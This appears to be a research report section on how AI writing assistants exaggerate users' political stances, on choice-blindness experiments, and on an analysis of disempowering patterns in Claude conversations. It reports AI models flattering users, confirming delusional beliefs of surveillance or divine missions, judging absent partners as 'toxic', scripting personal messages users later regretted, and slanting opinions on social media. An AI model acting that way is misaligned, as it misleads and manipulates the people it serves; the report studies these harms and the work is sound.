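In June and July 2025, 1,501 adults in the UK each rated their agreement with three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, from 0 to 100. For each proposal, they also listed at least two reasons for their opinion and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. The researchers asked writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to say which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

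Writers edited 23% of the drafts, usually changing only a few words. They preferred the AI version in 63.0% of the 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. In 52.1% of the cases where they preferred the AI version (about a third of all cases), they said it was because it better reflected their opinion.

The writers had already finished their own paragraphs, so saved effort doesn't explain the preference, though it may with predictive keyboards. It could explain why they edited so little. Röttger and colleagues point out that people may check a draft more carefully when they stand to lose something by misrepresenting themselves.

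Everyone in this study had also taken Mor Naaman's precaution of writing down their own thoughts first. It did not make them reject the AI's text or edit it much, but that doesn't show whether it protected their opinions.

Writers approved drafts easily even when the model had very little information about their views. In a third of cases, it received only a rating, such as 78 out of 100 for agreement with compulsory vaccination, and had to invent the reasons. Writers still edited fewer than 30% of these drafts and preferred the AI version more than half the time. The invented reasons may often have matched their own, since people on the same side of a familiar issue tend to share arguments. But writers evidently did not insist on a draft based on the reasons they had given.

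The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control, which could explain why the UK writers were comfortable approving drafts they had barely edited.

### How readers saw the writers

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them or that AI might have been involved. About ten readers judged each paragraph on 29 qualities, from the writer's confidence to their likely income. The researchers included all edits and excluded cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because they wanted to measure only text that writers would approve. The result is an output shift, measured against the writer's own paragraph.

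Readers rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. (An earlier version of the paper gives 4.3 and 7.4.) Supporters of a proposal tended to look more supportive, and opponents more opposed. The shift in confidence is about a third of the standard deviation among the human-written paragraphs. The largest change, about 23 points, was in how informative the paragraphs seemed. With AI, writers also seemed more optimistic, less angry, better educated and richer.

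The three models had largely the same effects. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on 100-point scales, the average distortion was 10.2 points when the model had only the writer's rating and 9.8 when it had the reasons. It fell to 5.9 points when the model was told to "improve" the writer's full paragraph and 4.5 when it was told to "rewrite" it. "Improve" apparently gives a model more freedom to apply its default standards of good writing.

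In two follow-up studies, the AI versions also affected what readers did and believed. In one, 802 readers received 20 pence for each paragraph and could pass any of the money to its author. The author would supposedly receive triple that amount and could return some. Readers trusted AI-assisted writers more. In the other study, 7,996 readers gave their opinion on political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each, and more distorted AI text persuaded them more.

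In these follow-ups, "distorted" means a large average change across the 20 qualities. The most distorted paragraphs may therefore have been those that gained the most clarity and information, rather than those that most misstated the writer's position. Still, a writer who mainly wants to persuade people has a reason to choose the AI version whether or not it is accurate.

### What writers said they would accept

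The researchers also asked writers how acceptable they would find each kind of change, from 0 to 100. Writers were happy for AI to make their writing seem clearer (80.8 on average), more informative (72.5) and more relevant (71.7). They generally disliked the idea of it changing how their political opinions, emotions or demographics came across. The two changes they accepted least were seeming more extreme (35.0) and seeming less open to changing their minds, though the measured shift in how open they seemed was very small, at less than one point.

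Röttger and colleagues see a tension between these answers and the writers' approval of drafts that made them look more extreme. But writers could sincerely object to looking more extreme and still approve those drafts if they couldn't see the effect. They answered a general question about AI, and nobody told them how readers had judged their two paragraphs.

### Disclaimers

If writers approve distorted drafts because they don't know that AI distorts their opinions, telling them should help. Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and showed most of them a pop-up message before they could edit the draft and again before they chose a version. One message described the two least welcome changes, including AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. Another described two welcome ones, greater clarity and relevance, and a third described all four.

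None of these messages had a reliable effect, and neither did the warnings about biased autocomplete. Writers who saw no message edited 23.1% of drafts and preferred the AI version in 57.8% of cases, and the other groups did not differ significantly from them on either measure. The study had only 154 to 185 writers per message, so it could have missed a change of several percentage points, but a large effect is unlikely.

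Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers prefer AI text. But the disclaimers only address ignorance of AI's general tendency to exaggerate. A writer who knows about that tendency still doesn't know whether AI has exaggerated in the draft in front of her. Comparing the draft with her own paragraph may not help, because she reads both knowing what she meant. A more specific warning could include estimates of where readers would place each text on the scale of agreement, such as 68 for her own paragraph and 80 for the draft. The researchers later trained models that could supply such estimates, but they didn't show writers the estimates.

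### Instructions to preserve the writer's stance

Another approach is to change the draft before the writer sees it. Röttger and colleagues tested two ways to do this with 769 more writers and 2,543 readers in December 2025 and January 2026. The model worked only from the writers' reasons, because drafts written that way were the most exaggerated in the main study. Each writer received one ordinary draft and one from each method, all on different proposals.

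The simpler method was to tell the model, in 113 words added to its instructions, that AI makes writers look more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. The shift towards extremity was 6.2 points with these words and 7.4 without them (p = 0.08). The instruction may have helped slightly, but most of the distortion remained.

The model may not have had enough information to preserve the writer's stance. People usually leave out their doubts when they give reasons for an opinion, and two people whose agreement is 65 and 95 could list the same reasons. This would also explain why drafts based on reasons exaggerated more than drafts based on the rating, which shows how strongly the writer agrees. Giving the model both the reasons and the rating would easily test this.

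Models also shift opinions when they have the full text, so missing information can't be the whole problem. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve short Twitter posts and turn single arguments into posts, on topics such as abortion, gun control and feminism. They told the models to preserve the original's voice and meaning. They measured the result with classifiers trained to score a text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with those of texts by known supporters and opponents.

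All nine models shifted opinions in a particular direction on most topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved the Twitter posts towards support on every topic except atheism. One of the nine was GPT-5.6 Luna, so the problem isn't limited to the 2025 models in the UK study.

A shift towards support makes supporters sound firmer and opponents milder, whereas the exaggeration that Röttger and colleagues measured pushes the two sides apart. Clearer writing is a poor explanation for this shift. The classifiers may partly measure how clearly a post takes a side rather than how strongly, so clearer writing alone could change the scores, but it should move the two sides in opposite directions. No writers reviewed the edited posts, so the study doesn't show whether people would publish them.

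A single instruction can have a large effect when it tells a model what to do. Tsirtsis and colleagues also recreated a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. The explanations supported posts opposing abortion more often than posts defending abortion rights. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers traced the imbalance to one line telling Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". An instruction not to distort is harder to follow, because the model would have to recognise its own slant.

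### Small shifts in a network

A writer might reasonably approve a small change to a single post, but the same change could matter more if an assistant makes it to everyone's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they see others express. The AI changes each expressed opinion x to mx + (1 − m)ν before others see it, where ν is the position that the AI treats as neutral. A smaller m means a stronger pull towards ν.

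Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.9. One edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. If people give their original opinion a weight of 20% and the posts they read a weight of 80%, the group eventually settles at about 0.59. This shift is almost three times as large as the shift from one edit, because people respond to edited posts and the AI edits their responses too.

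The researchers also found amplification in simulations on real social networks, but the simulated opinions changed according to the model's assumptions. Real people might discount posts that sound like AI or stop using the tool. The model still shows that individual approval is a weak safeguard for a group, since each writer sees only the shift in their own post.

### Choosing among ten drafts

The other method that Röttger and colleagues tested uses reward models, which are models trained to predict how people will judge a text. It doesn't ask the writing model to restrain itself. Instead, it generates several drafts and picks the one that should distort the writer's stance least:

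1. The researchers trained one reward model on 6,756 paragraphs to predict where readers would place the writer on the scale of agreement from 0 to 100.
2. They trained a second reward model on 3,378 lists of reasons to predict where readers would place the paragraph that the writer would write from those reasons. This estimate serves as the target, since people who ask an assistant for a draft usually have no paragraph of their own.
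3. When a new writer submits reasons, the writing model produces ten drafts.
4. For each draft, the program calculates the predicted distance from the midpoint of 50 and subtracts the target's distance from 50. A positive result means that the draft is too extreme, and a negative one means that it is too moderate.
5. The program drops the sign and multiplies the result by 0.688 for drafts that are too extreme or by 0.448 for the others. It shows the writer the draft with the lowest score.

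Suppose the target is 70, where 50 is the middle. A draft at 82 is 12 points too extreme, so it scores 12 × 0.688 = 8.3. A draft at 74 scores 4 × 0.688 = 2.8, and one at 65, which is 5 points too moderate, scores 5 × 0.448 = 2.2. The program picks the draft at 65 because it has the lowest score, although the one at 74 is closer to the target. The researchers set the weights in proportion to the share of writers who had objected to each kind of distortion, and more writers minded seeming too extreme than too moderate.

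The formula measures only the distance from the middle. A draft at 30 is also 20 points from 50, so it would get a perfect score of 0 while arguing against the writer's position. A model that works from a supporter's reasons will rarely write such a draft, but if the writer is nearly undecided, a draft could end up slightly on the wrong side without any penalty.

On new examples, the predictions were also off by an average of 6.2 points for paragraphs and 9.3 points for lists of reasons, about as large as the distortion they were supposed to correct. Selection can still work on average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out over many drafts, but it can fail for an individual writer.

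On average, it reduced the shift towards extremity from 7.4 to 3.4 points, a drop of 54.6% (calculated from unrounded figures). But writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% for ordinary drafts.

### Why the welcome effects shrank too

The selected drafts also lost some of what writers liked. The gain in apparent confidence shrank by 27.3%, the gain in clarity by 26.9% and the gain in apparent knowledge by 16.7%.

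The program did not use any of these qualities to choose drafts, but paragraphs that seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). A program that picks a less extreme draft will therefore often pick a more hesitant one. For example, "On balance, I would probably support this" is milder than "We must do this", but it also sounds less sure. Across the other qualities, the more closely a quality was correlated with extremity, the more its distortion shrank (r = 0.72).

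Röttger and colleagues suspect that the trade-off may be hard to resolve fully, because it comes from how readers judge text. Their experiment shows the trade-off only for a method based solely on extremity. A statement can be confident, clear and moderate, such as "I am certain that this is a close call." A program that also rewarded clarity and confidence could look for drafts like that, if the writing model produced any. The researchers did not test such a program, which would fail if readers took every clear statement for an extreme one.

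They think these side effects probably explain why fewer writers preferred the AI version. The drop could also have come from the technique used to get ten varied drafts out of a model, which may have produced weaker drafts than usual. Giving some writers a random draft from the ten would show how much of the drop came from the selection.

Whatever the cause, developers who judge their models by user approval have little reason to adopt a method that lowers it. Such judgments may even be the source of the distortion. Röttger and colleagues suggest that AI text exaggerates because developers train models to produce what human raters favour, and raters may favour text that sounds confident and well informed. (Users also rated risky conversations with Claude favourably, as a later section describes.)

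### Misstated or better stated

The selection experiment allows a rough estimate of how a writer's approval relates to the kind of draft she received. Suppose she is equally likely to receive an ordinary draft or a selected one, the kind that stays closer to her own paragraph. If she prefers the draft to her own text, the chance that it was a selected one falls from 50% to 48.8 ÷ (48.8 + 58.9) = 45%.

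This counts against the draft only if the writer's own paragraph states her opinion correctly. Many people write less forcefully than they feel, or run out of words before they have made their case. The AI version might then look extreme only because the writer's own text was too weak. This reading fits the most common reason writers gave for preferring the AI version, which was that it better reflected their opinion. If this reading is right, the selection method does harm by pulling drafts back towards a poor statement of the writer's view.

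Suppose a writer rates her agreement at 75 and readers place her own paragraph at 66. AI versions placed at 74 and 90 would both be more extreme than her paragraph, but the first would be closer to her opinion and the second further from it. The average shift of 4.5 points isn't enough to tell which kind of draft was more common, because it measures the difference between the two texts, not how far either is from the writer's opinion.

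Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves on the same questions, such as how confident they were, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This is the best evidence that the drafts misrepresented the writers, since drafts that corrected for weak writing should have made the impressions more accurate. They report this result in a single sentence, without giving the size of the drop in accuracy or mentioning extremity, so some drafts could still have stated a position better while overstating the writer's confidence.

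*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* reports a similar loss with personal traits. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), researchers used texts by people who had completed a questionnaire about their traits, and could identify those traits less accurately after a language model had edited the texts. The edited texts kept their core content, so a text can apparently reveal less about its writer and still express the writer's opinion well.

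### Approval of a style

Writers' approval also did not match a measurement in a study of personal style. For *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to produce texts in which they cared about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. The participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they listed the details, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini and spent at least two minutes editing it to match their style.

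The researchers compared the texts using embeddings designed to recognise who wrote a text. Editing brought the drafts closer to each person's own style, but they were still much closer to AI text. They were also more similar to drafts edited by other participants than to what the same person had written alone. Yet participants rated the edited texts about as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.19).

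Like the heavy users who wrote about money and happiness, Baumler and colleagues' participants thought the unedited drafts sounded less like them. After editing, they no longer perceived a difference, though the embeddings still showed a large one. Editing may therefore make a text feel like the writer's own before it removes most of what came from the model.

Baumler and colleagues also consider the opposite interpretation, that the embeddings measure features the writers don't care about. One participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and a few such corrections may be enough for a writer to recognise herself in a text. The comparison also used different tasks, and a person's apology will not read like her wedding vows even if she writes both alone. The writer's judgment arguably deserves more weight than the measurement on questions of style, but she has no such authority on how extreme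 a political paragraph will look to strangers.

### Did the writers change their minds?

Writers may also have approved the drafts because, like the tenant with the soft letter, they changed their minds while reading. If reading a firm draft moved a person's agreement from 70 to 80, she would be right to say that the draft reflects her opinion, but the assistant would have changed that opinion.

The study can't show whether the drafts changed writers' opinions, because writers rated their agreement only before they saw the draft. Opinions did shift in the autocomplete experiments, but those assistants were instructed to argue for one side. Writers might resist a draft even less when it supports their own side.

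Having writers rate their opinion a second time would help separate the three explanations. The test would need a comparison group that wrote a paragraph but saw no AI draft, because writing out one's reasons may strengthen an opinion by itself. If readers placed the AI draft closer to the writer's first rating than her own paragraph was, the draft stated her view better. If they placed it further away and her rating moved no more than in the comparison group, the draft misstated her view. If her rating moved towards the draft, the assistant had changed her opinion, and another rating some weeks later would show whether the change lasted.

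Readers and writers may use the scale differently, so the researchers should also ask writers to rate both paragraphs. If a writer rates the AI version 72 and readers rate it 85, the writer has approved a different opinion from the one readers will see in it.

Researchers could also test approval by making some drafts wrong on purpose. They could tell the model that the writer's agreement was 20 points higher than the writer had said, or that the writer took the opposite side. If writers approved these drafts as often as accurate ones, their approval would not be evidence that a draft is faithful.

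## Experiments in which people defend choices they did not make

In experiments with photographs and surveys since 2005, psychologists have let people make a choice, secretly swapped the chosen option for the rejected one, and asked them to explain their choice. Many people don't object, and give reasons for picking something they had turned down. Researchers call this choice blindness. In some experiments, people also came to prefer the option they had rejected. These experiments didn't use AI drafts, but a user might similarly take an assistant's corrected version for what she meant, defend it and come to want it.

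### Swapped photographs, jam and tea

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed the participant a photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen.

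Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that something had been wrong raised the figure to at most 26%. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike.

Independent raters judged the explanations for swapped photographs to be as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the swapped face had, so they can't have been recalling their original reasons. Others described the face they had really chosen. One, for example, praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

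*Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) found the effect outside the laboratory too. The researchers asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents, and had the shoppers sample their supposed choice again. Shoppers often missed even a switch between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam. According to the British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, giving shoppers more reason to care did not affect how often they noticed.

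### What people chose the second time

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had 40 people choose between pairs of faces, with three swaps per person, then rate the faces, and then choose from the same pairs again. Another 20 people did the same without the ratings. A further 20 looked at one face from each of six pairs for ten seconds after choosing, knowing whether it was the one they had chosen or rejected. They had chosen three of these faces and rejected the other three.

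| After the first choice, participants | Chose the same face again |
|---|---|
| Explained their real choice | 93.3% |
| Explained a swapped choice | 56.6% |
| Explained their real choice (no ratings) | 83.3% |
| Explained a swapped choice (no ratings) | 61.6% |
| Looked at the face they had chosen | 88.3% |
| Looked at the face they had rejected | 78.3% |

Swaps therefore reduced the share of people who kept to their choice by 37 percentage points in the first experiment and 22 in the second. These figures include the swaps that people noticed. When participants later rated the faces one at a time, they gave the rejected faces an average of 5.2 out of 10 if there had been a swap and 4.6 if there hadn't.

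The last row is the most relevant to assistants because it covers cases where people saw the alternative without believing they had chosen it. Its figure is 10 points lower than when the same people looked at the face they had chosen, but the group was so small that the difference could be chance. Most of the effect apparently came from believing the choice was their own.

The swaps also avoid a flaw in older research, in which people rated several items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated them again. People usually rated the chosen item higher the second time, but Chen and Risen (2010) found the same increase when people made both ratings before they chose. The choice had revealed a liking that the first rating missed. In a swap, the experimenter decides which option a person appears to have chosen. A study that only compared users who accepted an assistant's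 suggestion with users who rejected it would have the same flaw as the older research, since those who accepted may have liked the idea all along.

### Altered answers to political questions

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on political opinions, which should be harder to change than opinions about strangers' faces. At Lund University in Sweden, 140 people marked their agreement with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One statement was that the state should take over schools from local councils.

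The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had moved two of these answers to the other side of the scale, placing them between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. Participants read each statement aloud and said where their mark was and what it meant. Half of them, chosen at random, also explained why they held that view. Anyone could change an answer by pressing a button. The participants answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

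Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. Combining both experiments, the researchers estimate how far opinions had moved towards the false answer when people accepted it:

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only confirmed the answer | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Also explained it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

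A week later, 41% of the accepted altered answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer. Among unaltered answers, 12% and 17% had changed sides.

These shifts are among people who accepted the false answer, and they had been less sure of their opinions to begin with. The tablet chose at random which answers to alter, so the fairest measure of the effect of altering them compares all altered answers, including those people corrected, with all unaltered ones. That difference was about 12 or 13 points within minutes. After a week, it was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, so the effect lasted but was smaller than the table suggests.

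There is also less reason to accept the claim that explaining an answer strengthens the shift. People who had to explain their answers corrected about 10 percentage points more of the altered ones, so the accepted answers in the two groups may not be comparable. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift, which could be chance. People who spoke for longer in defence of an accepted answer did not shift further.

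A week is also a short test of whether a preference lasts, and the researchers measured survey answers rather than votes or other behaviour. Changes in preferences for faces may fade sooner. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Taya and colleagues (2014) in which swaps changed preferences at first but had no effect a week later.

### Did people really fail to notice?

All of these experiments rely on people to report swaps, but some may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which later showed them the wrong photograph eight times. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the swaps, they picked out 83% of the ones they had not reported from a sheet of pairs, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said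 they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant reacted with "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for choosing it.

This is a serious challenge, but how serious depends on the pictures. When 23 other people judged black-and-white faces, as in the 2005 experiment, they identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Some may have noticed a swap and then forgotten which face it involved, but many probably never noticed. People also have more chances to become suspicious with eight swaps than with three.

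Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people report a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted a computerised version of the experiment with a fake Windows error. An actor playing a researcher then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. On the next swap, 44% of people who had met the incompetent researcher reported the mismatch, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. The gap had largely closed by the last swap. Users who trust an assistant may likewise blame themselves when its output differs from what they remember asking for.

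Inattention is a poor explanation for the political results, because participants read the statements and their marks aloud. Weak opinions explain more, since average confidence in the first experiment was 56 out of 100 for the altered answers that people accepted and 70 for those they corrected. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also cites a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. But most of the unaltered answers in Lund stayed on the same side for a week, so the participants weren't answering at random. People can apparently have an opinion that is stable when left alone and still accept its opposite as their own.

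### Inferring a preference from an apparent choice

Johansson and colleagues attribute the change in preferences to self-perception, one of the possible explanations Williams-Ceci raised for the effect of biased autocomplete. According to this theory, people have limited direct access to their own preferences and partly infer them from their behaviour. A person who sees a mark next to "agree" and believes she put it there concludes that she agrees, even if she didn't put it there.

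A participant may also remember something of her real answer. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people combine this memory with the false answer they were shown. If someone marked 80, then saw her mark at 25 and gave both equal weight, she would answer (80 + 25) ÷ 2 = 52.5 the next time. The average shifts measured a few minutes after the false feedback fit this pattern. On this view, people are responding sensibly to misleading evidence about themselves.

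Cognitive dissonance, which Williams-Ceci also raised, predicts nearly the same results, but only if the person feels some discomfort at the mismatch. Johansson and colleagues favoured self-perception mainly because early eye-tracking data showed that people's pupils did not widen, as they do in surprise, when they failed to report a swap. If people weren't surprised, they presumably had no discomfort to relieve. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found that pupils did widen during unreported swaps, as did a 2023 study it cites. That argument for self-perception no longer holds, though wider pupils don't prove that people felt discomfort.

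Wanting to be consistent may also lead people to repeat a choice they think they made. *The right face at the wrong place* raises this possibility and notes that nobody had tested whether it accounts for the size of the preference change. A desire for consistency could easily explain a second choice a few minutes later, but it is a less natural explanation for an opinion that remains shifted after a week, unless people still remember the false answer.

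### When people know that a computer chose

Participants in these experiments were mistaken about what they had answered. The tenant who sends a conciliatory letter knows that the assistant drafted it, and this difference may be enough to make the analogy fail.

In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues (2010), people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed on a screen too briefly to see, but the screen showed only nonsense symbols. They still gave higher ratings to the destinations they had supposedly chosen. *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, a paper on the same effect, reports that ratings rose when people believed they had made the choice, but not when they believed a computer had made it. Johansson and colleagues cite a follow-up that found some of the changes still present three years later.

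If this result carries over to assistants, an agent that picks a product by itself should have little effect through self-perception, because the buyer knows the agent made the choice. But a user who accepts a suggestion has made a choice herself, so she can draw a conclusion about herself from it without anyone deceiving her. That conclusion may be wrong if she accepted the suggestion only to save time, or if, like the UK writers, she approved a draft after barely editing it.

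Silent corrections are closer to the experiments, because a user can mistake the system's change for her own decision. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) points out that people can also miss visible changes, such as a brief one outside the part of the screen they are watching. Even then, the user can often look back at what she typed, whereas participants in the political experiments had only the altered mark in front of them.

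Users may also forget what the assistant contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they tried to recall the source of each idea. When the idea came from working with the chatbot but the participant wrote the sentence alone, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than for unaided work. For example, if people were right about 95% of their unaided ideas, they would be right about only 49% of these. Someone who mistakes an assistant's idea for her own has the kind of false belief that choice blindness requires, but people can also mistake their own ideas for the assistant's. The study did not test whether people came to agree with the ideas.

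### The missing test with AI

No published experiment appears to have tested what users later want after researchers secretly alter an AI's edit of their text, a recommendation or an agent's choice and present the result as the user's own decision.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to this report's question. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and picked the better one, as workers do to help train AI models. In 200 of the comparisons, the next page showed the rejected reply as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed 9% of the swaps. One participant chose a reply linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, then defended the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". However, participants had not written either reply and probably cared little about which was better. Wu didn't measure their later preferences, so the experiment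 shows that choice blindness can occur with AI text but not that it changes what people want.

In a direct test, an assistant could change one claim in some participants' essays and leave the other essays unaltered as a baseline. Researchers would randomly label each changed passage as the participant's own words or as the assistant's edit, and would measure all participants' opinions before the edits and some weeks after. If opinions moved only when people believed the words were their own, clearly marking an assistant's changes would protect against this kind of influence.

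The same test could include asking participants to explain the changed claim. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested whether writing down reasons reduces uncritical acceptance. In the experiment, 65 students had to justify accepting or rejecting each of eight AI writing suggestions, while another 65 only accepted or rejected them. Strandberg and colleagues' results suggest that having to give reasons may help people catch a claim they disagree with, but may also strengthen their attachment to one they accept.

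## Signs of distorted values in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Almost all the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers set the task and participants had little to lose. The stakes can be much higher outside experiments, such as when someone asks an assistant what to write to an ex-partner. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The study shows what people ask for in ordinary use and how an assistant responds, but rarely whether anyone changed as a result.

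### Beliefs, judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues call an interaction disempowering if it affects a person in any of three ways. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

- Her beliefs about reality become less accurate. The assistant might convince her that the area is degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there.
- Her value judgments stop being her own. She knows the facts, but the assistant pushes her into the view that economic needs should come before the environment, or the reverse.
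- Her actions stop fitting her values. She wants to protect the forest but is short of time, so she has the assistant draft her public comment, and the comment fails to express her position.

The second is close to an attitude shift, and the third is an output shift that goes against what the person wants. The researchers define values as guiding principles that hold across situations, as opposed to passing preferences. They accept a change in values that a person has thought through and recognises as her own. A user who is happy with completely changed values might therefore not count as disempowered, even if she would never have adopted them without the assistant.

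Because a transcript seldom shows a person's values, the researchers mostly rated the potential for these harms. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, and so could harm the patient, whether or not any harm occurs.

### How models rated the conversations

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded the clearly technical or malicious conversations from this sample, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then followed written guidelines to rate the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also described what the user and the assistant had done in the flagged conversations. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers, who did not read the conversations themselves. The quotations in these summaries are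 illustrations and may not be the users' exact words.

For actions, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild. Regularly asking what to do about important matters counts as moderate, as does having the assistant write a dating profile with little input from the user. In severe cases, users hand over many decisions to the assistant, usually in several areas of life.

These guidelines measure how much a person delegates in matters that involve her values, not whether the result matches what she wanted. If the tenant had asked for a complaint and sent whatever the assistant wrote, a faithful letter and a softened one could have received the same rating.

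To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations that users had submitted to Anthropic as feedback. Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often the classifier raises false alarms in ordinary traffic. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, these mistakes would make up about two-thirds of all the severe cases it found. The method probably misses real cases too, since in a separate test the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

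### How often, and in which conversations

The table shows the approximate rates that Anthropic gives in its summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments that are not the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that do not fit the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

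Delegated actions are the most common kind at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level, probably because that level requires someone to hand over so much. Even the lowest rate in the table amounts to about 250 conversations in one week's sample. Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

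Conversations about personal matters were flagged most often. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, but fewer than 1% of those were flagged.

In conversations about beliefs, the most common problem was flattery. Claude agreed with users who thought they were under surveillance or had a divine mission, sometimes with a capitalised "CONFIRMED". In conversations about value judgments, it typically judged people it knew only from the user's account. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users they deserved better. The users had nearly always asked for a judgment, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely argued with the answer.

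Distortion potential was also more common when users seemed vulnerable, dependent on Claude, or attached to it, and when they treated it as an authority. The method may explain part of this association, because the same model rated both the user's state and the distortion potential from the same text. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

### Messages for personal decisions

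In the pattern closest to this report's question, the assistant writes the whole message for a personal decision, and the user appears to send it unchanged. Sharma and colleagues call this complete scripting. It was the most common mechanism in conversations flagged for actions, and personal relationships were the most common subject. In one group of severe cases, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before sending. Users asked what to say, apparently sent the text with little or no editing, and came back for the next message.

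Röttger and colleagues thought higher stakes might make people check AI drafts more carefully. These users had a lot at stake but seem to have edited very little. However, the classifier selected them because they delegated so much, so their behavior doesn't show how careful most people are.

In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample, the classifier found that a user had acted under Claude's influence and regretted it. A summary of around 50 such cases describes people who sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Afterwards they said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

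These remarks are the study's best evidence that an assistant's words replaced what a person would have wanted to say, but they are hard to turn into a rate. The count of 270 is an underestimate, because most people who regret a message will not go back to the same conversation to say so. However, it may also include people who meant what they sent. The classifier's guidelines accept "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" as linking the regret to the AI, but people also regret messages they wrote themselves and meant, if the reply is bad enough. The category also includes regret about using Claude too much, which need not involve a message.

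Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably been distorted. A case counted only if the user adopted a value from Claude and later disowned it as a product of Claude's influence, all within one conversation. Users who kept the new value were not counted, so the absence of such cases is very weak evidence that assistants don't change users' values.

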